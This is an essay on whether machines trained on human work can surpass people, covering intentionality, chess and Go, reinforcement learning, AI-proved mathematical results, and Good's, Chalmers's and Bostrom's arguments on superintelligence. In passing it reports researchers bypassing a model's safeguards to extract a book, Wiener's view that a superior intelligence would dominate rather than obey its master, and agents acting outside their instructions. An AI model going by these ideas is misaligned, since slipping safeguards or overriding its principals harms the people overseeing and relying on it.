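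The first half of this dilemma rests on a confusion between following a proof and finding one. Checking an answer is often far easier than discovering it, as with a crossword. If a machine produced a thousand important proofs in a week, and each would have taken mathematicians a century to find but took them a month to check, the machine would have far surpassed them even though they could understand every proof. The second half is also open to question, since mathematicians already accept some results that a computer has checked and no person could. Kelly mentions the four-colour theorem, whose 1976 proof relied on billions of calculations. Some experts, Kelly notes, refuse to call it a proof, but nobody has drawn a flat map that needs five colours.

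Kelly accepts that success can be measured more objectively outside mathematics, for example by whether a bridge stands or a drug eliminates a virus. He describes an AI that finds such a drug as a tool for human discovery, like a microscope. We can accept that description and still ask whether machines can find better drugs than chemists can.

### Borrowed purposes

Kelly's discussion of moral agents and Samuel's of intentions both suggest that a machine has only the purposes people give it. Philosophers express this by distinguishing original from derived intentionality. A shopping list has derived intentionality, because its marks are about milk only if someone uses them that way. In Searle's view, the shopper's thought about milk has original intentionality, because it does not depend on anyone else's interpretation. If everything in a machine is like the list, the machine's goals and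 meanings are really ours.

In a 1987 essay, Dennett argued that people are in the same position. He began with an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If its owner ships it to Panama, where a quarter-balboa coin has the same size and weight, the same state registers quarter-balboas. The state's meaning depends on the job people give the machine, so its intentionality is derived.

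Dennett then asked readers to imagine that they want to live in the twenty-fifth century, so they build a robot to look after their hibernation capsule for four hundred years. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with other, possibly competing robots. Its builders can't foresee all this, so they have to make it able to form its own plans. By the rule for the drinks machine, all of the robot's purposes still belong to the sleeper. But the biologist Richard Dawkins had described human beings as survival machines for their genes, which built them by natural selection. By the same rule, human purposes are derived too. Dennett concluded that either derived purposes are real enough or nobody has real ones. In 1964, Burck had reported a similar comparison by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI research, who held that genes program people at birth and experience programs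 them after that.

Critics of Dennett reply that evolution is not an agent. Neither genes nor natural selection wants or plans anything, so they had no purposes to pass on, and human purposes must begin with humans. An engineer, by contrast, has purposes and gives the machine some of them.

They are right about evolution, and Dennett agreed that it has no foresight. But if a process without purposes produced creatures that have them, then purposes can arise without another agent to supply them. Training might then produce purposes in a machine too, unless the engineer's plan somehow prevents it, and it is hard to see why it would. Suppose two parents choose an embryo for its musical promise and raise their daughter to be a violinist. They had a plan for her before she existed, but when she plays, the feeling for the music and the wish to play are hers. Or suppose a freak accident assembled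 an exact duplicate of Dennett's robot. The two robots would behave identically for four hundred years. If only the accidental one had purposes of its own, then having them would make no difference to what anything could do.

Another reply is that people, unlike machines, choose their goals. This is a real difference between people and the machines of Samuel's day. People use contraception, go on hunger strike and abandon careers their parents chose for them, whereas Samuel's program could not have decided that it preferred give-away checkers. Today's language models choose many intermediate steps but usually take the overall task from a user. People do not choose their goals from nothing, though, since they give up some because of others and got the earliest from their biology and upbringing. The difference may therefore be one of degree, in how much of its own motivation a system can examine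 and change.

Samuel was also too sure that a machine's goals are its programmer's. A machine follows the rule someone wrote down, which may not be what that person wanted. Wiener imagines a computer that runs a bottle factory for maximum output. It makes so many unsellable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before he realises he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagines a machine that learns strategy from a war game and wins on points but sacrifices the country's survival. Samuel could call these results human mistakes, and in a sense they are, but it would be odd to call full warehouses the owner's purpose when he never intended to fill them.

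Even if people set all of a machine's goals, this would not limit how well it achieved them. A barrister argues for whatever her client wants and may be far cleverer than the client. The goal-achievement definition still applies in such cases, since it doesn't depend on who set the goal. Wiener doubted that a less intelligent master would even stay in charge, because he argued that complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience. He thought that a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

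Samuel did not treat the lack of a will as a limit on what computers could do. Samuel (1981) commented on an older paper in which Wiener had concluded, in 1952, that computers posed no danger from an independent will, only from human stupidity built into machinery. Samuel wrote that this conclusion still held. In drafts of these comments, he also wrote that computers were already handling, or soon would handle, many tasks once thought to require humans.

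## Whether a machine trained on human work can surpass it

A language model begins by learning to imitate what people have written, so it depends on human work far more than Samuel's checkers program did. This dependence seems to support the claim about ability, the only reading of the objection that would rule out superhuman AI, because a machine with only human work to learn from might do no better than the best of that work. But a machine can also combine the work of many people and learn from the results of its own attempts.

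### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose three people are choosing between two chess moves. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and they decide by majority vote. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, more often than any one member, although nobody has taught the group anything. A majority of eleven such people would be right about 75 per cent of the time.

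The gain disappears if the players share their mistakes. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook and err in the same positions, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. Voting makes things worse if the players err independently and each is right only 40 per cent of the time, because a majority of three is then right about 35 per cent of the time.

A model that has learned to predict people's moves can hold a similar vote. Suppose that in some position half the players in its training games make the good move, 30 per cent make one blunder and 20 per cent make another. A model that plays each move as often as the players did will be as erratic as they were. But its developers can adjust a setting called temperature, T, which changes each move's probability from p to

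q = p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all the moves).

At a temperature of 1, the good move keeps its 50 per cent probability. At 0.5 this rises to 66 per cent, and at 0.1 to more than 99 per cent. A low temperature therefore makes the model play the most popular move nearly every time.

In *Transcendence*, an early test of this idea, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the kind used in language models on written records of chess games. One version learned only from players rated up to 1000, and another only from players rated up to 1300. At low temperature, both played at about 1500, above anyone in their training games. That is still ordinary play, since newcomers to Lichess, the website that supplied the games, start at 1500. A third version, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a lack of diversity in the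 stronger players' games, which fits the voting example, where mistakes cancel out only if they differ.

The experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can never beat the people it imitates, but averaging can only remove mistakes that a minority of players make. In a position where most players choose the same blunder, a low temperature makes the model choose it almost every time. Averaging also cannot find a good move that nobody has considered.

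Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model might outdo its sources. They trained models on the output of simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts. They call the averaging of mistakes "skill denoising". "Skill selection" means relying on the right expert for each question, as someone might ask a doctor about a rash and a lawyer about a lease. "Skill generalization" means going beyond what any one expert can do, for example by combining facts from two experts to answer a question neither could answer alone. They found that several kinds of diversity in the training data helped. No single person has read more than a tiny fraction of what a language model learns from, so selecting and combining could take a model well beyond any individual, even if every fact it used came from a person.

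### Predicting what people write

Another argument is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that nothing limits a predictor to the intelligence of the people whose words it predicts. For example, a web page might list numbers followed by their prime factors, such as "8633 = 89 × 97". The writer could produce each line by multiplying two primes, but a model given only "8633 =" has to factor the number, which is harder. A chemist can write "the mixture turned blue" after watching it happen, but predicting the word "blue" takes some knowledge of chemistry. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a detective story whose last page names the murderer. The author chose the murderer in advance, while a reader has to work out who it is from the clues.

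Perfect prediction of human writing would therefore require abilities that no human has. If the primes are large enough, this would include factoring numbers that nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time. This shows that the training goal does not limit a machine to human ability, but not that training comes close to perfect prediction.

Training also gives a model little reward for learning the hard cases. A model that guessed at random among the 21 two-digit primes would get a penalty of about 3.0 on the first factor of 8633, and a model that could factor would get almost none. But if that is the only hard token in a thousand, learning to factor reduces the average penalty by just 0.003, and better spelling may reduce it more.

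Prediction also requires the model to reproduce mistakes. If a school essay gives the wrong date for a battle, the best prediction is that same wrong date, even if the model has learned the right one. A model could contain more knowledge than the writer had and show no sign of it, which is one reason developers train models further after the prediction stage.

### Learning from results

A program that learns from results can learn without being shown good moves, as long as it has a way to find out whether a move worked. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described its method in 2017.

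For each position, AlphaGo Zero's network gave a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 continuations. This search usually found better moves than the network's first guesses and produced a new set of move probabilities, π. Apart from a small technical term, training adjusted the network to reduce

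(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where z is the actual result of the game and the sum covers all the moves. The second part is the same kind of penalty that a language model gets for a poor prediction. The difference is in the target. A language model learns to predict what a person wrote, but AlphaGo Zero learned to predict what its own search would choose. As the network improved, the search improved too, and this gave the network a better target.

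DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored some variations that they had not known.

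People still supplied the rules, the design and the goal, but no examples of good play. This was enough because a computer can play out a game of Go exactly and determine who won. Few human activities can be simulated and judged so exactly. A company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then people may disagree about why.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Developers of language models use the same idea on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model starts with what it learned from human text. Researchers disagree about whether the training adds new abilities or only makes the model use its existing ones more reliably.

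They usually test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems before training. Its pass@1 is 10 per cent, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve all ten. After training, suppose it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 has risen to 60 per cent, while its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100 to 60 per cent. The model has become much more useful, but it can no longer solve four of the problems.

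Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several families and sizes of model. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with only a few attempts per problem, but the original models often caught up and overtook them as attempts increased. Given 128 attempts, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of one problem set before reinforcement learning than after it. Yue and colleagues concluded that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already present in the originals.

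In this test, a model with hundreds of attempts may get the right answer by luck, especially if the answer is a small whole number. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest problems by hand, and in most of them found at least one attempt with sound reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also cites earlier theoretical work that gives a reason to expect their result. In many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the original model already gives good answers some of the time. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score, so there are no better attempts for training to reinforce.

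Researchers on the other side argue that models can learn to combine skills in new ways. In 2025 Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of simple operations, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model learned to handle longer combinations than it had practised. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes a similar experiment with mathematics problems. The researchers joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. They trained models on these pairs and tested them on chains of three, measuring average accuracy over eight attempts.

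| Model size (adjustable numbers) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These are large gains on chains longer than any used in training. But average accuracy cannot show whether the original models could have solved the same chains with more attempts, so the experiment does not refute Yue and colleagues.

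*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers taught models to solve two kinds of small algebra problem, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. A model whose earlier training had included chains of two improved, but one that had learned the separate skills without ever seeing a chain did not. The researchers note that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

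In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), researchers raised pass@256 above the original model's level for models from three families, but the new patterns of reasoning came from a teacher. The researchers first found the problems at or beyond the limit of what a model could solve, then gave it the teacher's guidance on those problems, and only then used reinforcement learning.

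These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can extend skills a model already has some grasp of but struggles to create a skill from nothing. The experiments used fairly small models, so they may not show what the largest training runs can do. Even sharpening alone could take a model past people. A model that would write a correct proof of an open problem once in a million attempts would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of success, and somebody would have to find the correct proof among the wrong ones. If training raised the chance to one in ten, seven attempts would be enough. The proof would have been "already present" in the original model only in the sense that the model had a tiny chance of producing it, and no human would have written it before.

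### Tracing a model's words

If models only repeated their sources, researchers should be able to find those sources. Several groups have tried to measure how much of a model's text appears elsewhere. In 2024, Ximing Lu and colleagues developed a "creativity index", which they calculate by searching a huge collection of web pages for stretches of a text. If 60 words of a 100-word passage belong to sequences of at least five words that appear in the collection, the passage is 40 per cent original at the five-word minimum. The index combines the results for a range of minimum lengths.

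By this measure, professional writers scored about 66 per cent higher on average than the language models of the time. The further training that turns a predictor into an assistant lowered the models' scores by about 30 per cent. In the same year, William Merrill and colleagues compared the output of a family of open models with the text the models had learned from, and similarly found that human writing contained more new sequences of five or more words than the models' writing.

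Models can also store whole works. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford reported that they had bypassed the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had released a year earlier, and recovered about 96 per cent of one book almost word for word. The credit for such output belongs to the book's author.

But originality of wording is a poor guide to originality of thought. A random string of words would score very well on the creativity index, and a great proof can consist almost entirely of stock phrases such as "it follows that". In 2025, Arkadiy Saakyan and colleagues asked expert writers to judge individual expressions, and the experts found only about 9 per cent of the most novel quarter creative. These studies show that older models leaned on existing phrases more than good writers do, but not whether a model can solve a problem that nobody has solved.

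### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems are a better test, because a model cannot have copied a solution that does not exist. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left many hundreds of them. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It may try each problem only once and has to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

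GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models in the first run solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and across all attempts it solved five.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
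| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in every attempt, so luck is an unlikely explanation for those two.

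People chose the problems, wrote or checked the Lean statements, and provided the software. They also gave the model an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Nobody suggested a method for any particular problem. Astra solved five of the 68 problems, all of which mathematicians had failed to solve. It may have failed on some of the others because it had to write its proofs in Lean. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

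By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the 722 manuscripts, on 372 problems, that OpenAI published on 6 October after giving about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims to have solved 63 per cent of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

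About 42 per cent of the results came with Lean proofs. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also repaired 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the list of problems its model had failed to solve (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

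A Lean check guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but somebody still has to confirm that this is the statement people care about. It also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper gives the same proof. In September OpenAI released a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean proof and the paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean proof is probably a genuine solution. OpenAI also says its model has proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another famous question, but it has not released the 1,147-page proof, so outsiders cannot yet count it as evidence.

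It is unclear how much people contributed to the October results. OpenAI chose the collection of problems, and people edited one of the most important papers to make it easier to read. But Leech and colleagues found that the company had published its prompts for only ten of the results. Some of the questions were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion that several mathematicians suspect the model thought of them itself. If they are right, the model did part of the work that critics usually reserve for people.

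The Navier–Stokes solution also led to a dispute over credit. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). If the allegation were true, people would have supplied some of the central ideas and the result would be a joint achievement, but it would still go beyond what the two had proved without the model.

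### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result in OpenAI's October release concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), while Riemann's conjecture would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10²⁴, the limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹². The result came with a Lean proof, which an outsider has replicated.

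Six weeks later Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full conjecture in about 17 million lines of Lean. He had developed the proof with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day, after running several independent checking programs. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

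Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered the search towards an approach he found promising, so the proof is less clear evidence than the Erdős runs of what a machine can do alone. But he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) he does not yet understand every argument in the proof. The problem is also far more famous than those in the Erdős runs, and mathematicians had tried to solve it for more than 160 years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes its president as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

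Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people created, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. She is right that the ideas came from people, and neither Claude nor any human could have proved the conjecture without the mathematics of the last two centuries. But every mathematician had access to the same structures and none had found a proof, so her remark doesn't show that training on human work limits a machine to human ability. She also said that mathematics is about understanding why something is true as well as whether it is, which suggests that the achievement is incomplete. If nobody can yet explain the proof, mathematicians know that the conjecture is true but lack much of the insight they hoped a proof would bring.

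### An enzyme system and two research projects

Outside mathematics, the evidence is weaker. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked it to search a large DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic estimated that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis.

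Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings but had shared some with Claude while using it for coding and writing. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work, and adds that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, though not the pattern beside it.

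If Anthropic is right, Claude quickly and independently found something that a specialist group had also found. If Mestre's suspicion is right, Claude may have been repeating what he had told it. Either way, it did not go beyond what people already knew, at least on the central point. People also supplied the database and the general direction, and carried out the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it could be useful for editing genes.

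The results were worse in a study of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), tested whether agents could answer a research question, not just carry out tasks with a clear solution. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that no model could have seen the answers, and gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer each one. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the work.

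The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a small sample, and the original authors may have judged the agents' work too strictly if it did not resemble their own. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed. But the failure fits the evidence on reinforcement learning. A mathematical agent can submit an attempted proof to Lean, see where it fails and try again thousands of times. The agents in this study had to judge which experiments were worth running and whether the results meant anything, and no program could check those judgments.

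## What each position implies for superhuman AI

Suppose newer agents repeat those two research projects and the original authors accept both answers. Some people would say that a machine had begun to outdo researchers. Others would accept the results but deny that the machine had acted intelligently, saying that it had only simulated research or that the credit belonged to people. Those who had argued that no machine could do this work would be surprised.

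Objections to superhuman AI therefore concern either whether a machine could be called "intelligent" or how well it could perform. The Chinese room and Lerchner's mapmaker argument concern only the first question. Both are compatible with a program performing as well as anyone could wish, so no achievement by a machine could count against them. Samuel's objection concerned performance. He argued against Wiener that people would always remain superior to their machines, and a machine that did better than people would refute him.

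### From Turing to Bostrom

Wilks (2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning: "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we ..." Turing added that even if people could keep control, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. In another talk that year, he said that thinking machines would probably soon surpass our "feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen each other's wits.

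I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once people had a good enough machine, they could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design even better machines. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

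His definition is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was hopeless at poetry and law could start the same process if it were far better than people at designing machines.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom also defined superintelligence by performance, as an intellect that does much better than humans in virtually every field of interest. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, points out that Bostrom called this definition "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, Bostrom said that, contrary to Searle, such a machine could have true intentionality, but that the question seemed irrelevant to his book.

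### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned Good's idea into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
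3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research. A critic who heard Chalmers present the argument complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that he refused to define the three terms. The published paper does define them, though the comparison with a mouse is imprecise.

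Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to approximate its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Neither reason shows how long this would take. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

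For the second premise, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can then improve. Machine learning is a plausible candidate, because developers can change the learning algorithm or extend the training. Human reproduction isn't such a method, because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses, and copying a brain isn't one either, because a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. It would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the limit of possible intelligence, as an opponent could argue, and on Υ, at least, a score higher than any human's is always possible.

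Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious, because he stipulates that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave. He thinks that Searle and Block are wrong about machine minds, but he doesn't need to show it. If machines produce apparently superintelligent outputs, he says, they will transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent. Someone who accepts the Chinese room argument in full can therefore accept all of Chalmers's premises and his conclusion, while refusing to use the word "intelligence" as he does.

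### Whether intelligence keeps producing more intelligence

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human makers, and each later machine improves on its maker by the same proportion, the machine in generation n is 1.1ⁿ times as intelligent as the humans. The 49th generation is the first to be more than 100 times as intelligent.

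Now suppose that the gains halve, so that the first machine is 10 per cent better than its makers, the next 5 per cent better than the first, and the next 2.5 per cent better again. The product

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

never goes above about 1.21. Every machine can still build a better one, for ever, yet none is even a quarter more intelligent than the people who started the process. So it isn't enough for Good's argument that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. The improvements also have to stay large.

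Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answers that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects among people, since Turing helped invent the computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing built on the work of earlier mathematicians and engineers, and comparing two humans shows little about what happens far above the human range. Later improvements might also be harder to find because earlier designers have already made the easy ones.

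The choice of scale also matters. If machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16, each doubles the score of the one before. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their percentage gains shrink. Υ has a fixed maximum, so if humans already score more than a hundredth of it, nothing can score a hundred times as high as they do. Chalmers accepts that the argument works only for some scales and restricts it to those that match the intuitive idea of intelligence. But people can't judge very precisely by intuition how much more intelligent one thing is than another.

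He also offers a version that doesn't need a scale of intelligence. It requires an ability G that amplifies itself, so that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G, and an ability H that people care about and that rises, however slowly, as G does. G might be programming and H some kind of reasoning. If people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, both abilities will grow enormously, again absent defeaters. Chalmers finds it easier to believe that H could be the capacity to do science than the capacity to be happy.

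Recent results leave the choice of G open. In the study of AI research, agents did the engineering without help but failed at the research. If better AI comes mainly from better engineering, programming ability may be enough for machines to keep improving AI. But if it depends on judging which ideas are worth testing, machines that program very well will speed up human researchers without replacing them, and people will still limit the pace. Success in mathematics doesn't settle the choice either, because proving a theorem about prime numbers takes a different skill from designing a better theorem prover.

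Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, and says that a modest gain in intelligence with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion. He thinks that if anything stops such an explosion, it will most likely be a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent it.

### Searle's review of Bostrom

In his review of Bostrom's book in The New York Review of Books (9 October 2014), Searle argued that superintelligent computers could not rise up and kill us by themselves, because they would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He reasoned that a machine can set out to destroy people only if it really wants to, and that nothing can really want anything without consciousness. He also denied that Deep Blue had literally played chess, because a player has to be conscious that, say, a knight is threatening her queen, and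 Deep Blue was not conscious of anything.

This does not limit how well machines can perform. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle granting that behaviour is enough for many purposes. He asked who cares that a computer is not conscious if it can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess. He also found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. He denied only that machines could decide to do so because of their own beliefs and desires.

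Hibbard replies that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, regardless of what goes on inside the machine. MIRI illustrates this by imagining a giant chess set on which Deep Blue moves the pieces and a robotic knight crushes anyone standing on a captured square. A person trapped on the board would want to know which positions the program tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

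In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated decisions in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million. No malice was involved, and MIRI notes that Bostrom's concern was closer to this than to a robot rebellion. A system might be very good at predicting the results of actions and picking those that best serve its goal, while the goal its designers wrote down was not quite what they wanted. Because money, materials and computing power help with almost any goal, such a system could come to treat people as competitors or obstacles without hating them, much as an invasive species drives out its rivals. In 2026 several AI developers reported that their agents had acted outside their instructions, and such actions could harm people whether or not the agents had real motives.

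Searle could answer that "goal" and "compete" are metaphors when applied to a program. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Bostrom's argument doesn't require motivation in Searle's sense. It requires only that the system reliably selects actions that lead to a certain result, which an engineer can check without deciding what a desire is.

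Superhuman performance doesn't make a machine dangerous by itself. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that people associate intelligence with domination only because the two evolved together in one species of primate. He is right that a machine's ability doesn't reveal its goals. But the danger then depends on which goals the machine has and how well people have tested and constrained it, whereas Searle thought he could rule the danger out by philosophical argument alone.

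Whether the machine has a mind does matter for other reasons. MIRI says that if it were conscious, people would have to consider its welfare, as they do a bear's, even though they could predict the bear's behaviour just as well without knowing whether it feels anything. Blame might also depend on real intentions. False beliefs about a machine's mind can also do harm. In The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Ned O'Gorman worries less about future machines with minds than about people who already treat computers as though they had beliefs and desires.

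### Floridi's agency without intelligence

Searle's review also covered a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who agrees with him that digital systems cannot think or know. Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that systems act, adapt and get things done without understanding. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that ordinary artefacts outperform us in ever more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". Searle's published reply attacked Floridi's theory of information but did not dispute this claim.

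Searle and Floridi both deny that computers think, but they disagree about whether computers are agents. Floridi says they are, and he is clearly right in the broad sense of "agent" that the goal-achievement definition uses, but Searle meant the word in a richer sense.

Floridi attributes the success of these systems to people having adapted the world to suit them. A warehouse robot, for example, does well because its owners have put barcodes on the shelves and kept the floors flat. This suggests a limit on performance, since such a system should struggle in places that nobody has adapted for it. The limit may not last, because people keep adapting more of the world to machines. GPT-6 Astra also did well in games that came without instructions, although computer games are still very orderly environments. Floridi thought the pressing problem was what these adapted environments enable machines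 to achieve.

### Landgrebe and Smith's mathematical limit

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a much stronger claim than Searle or Floridi. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (second edition, 2025), they argue that machines cannot equal human intelligence, for mathematical reasons.

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
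2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to reproduce what it does.
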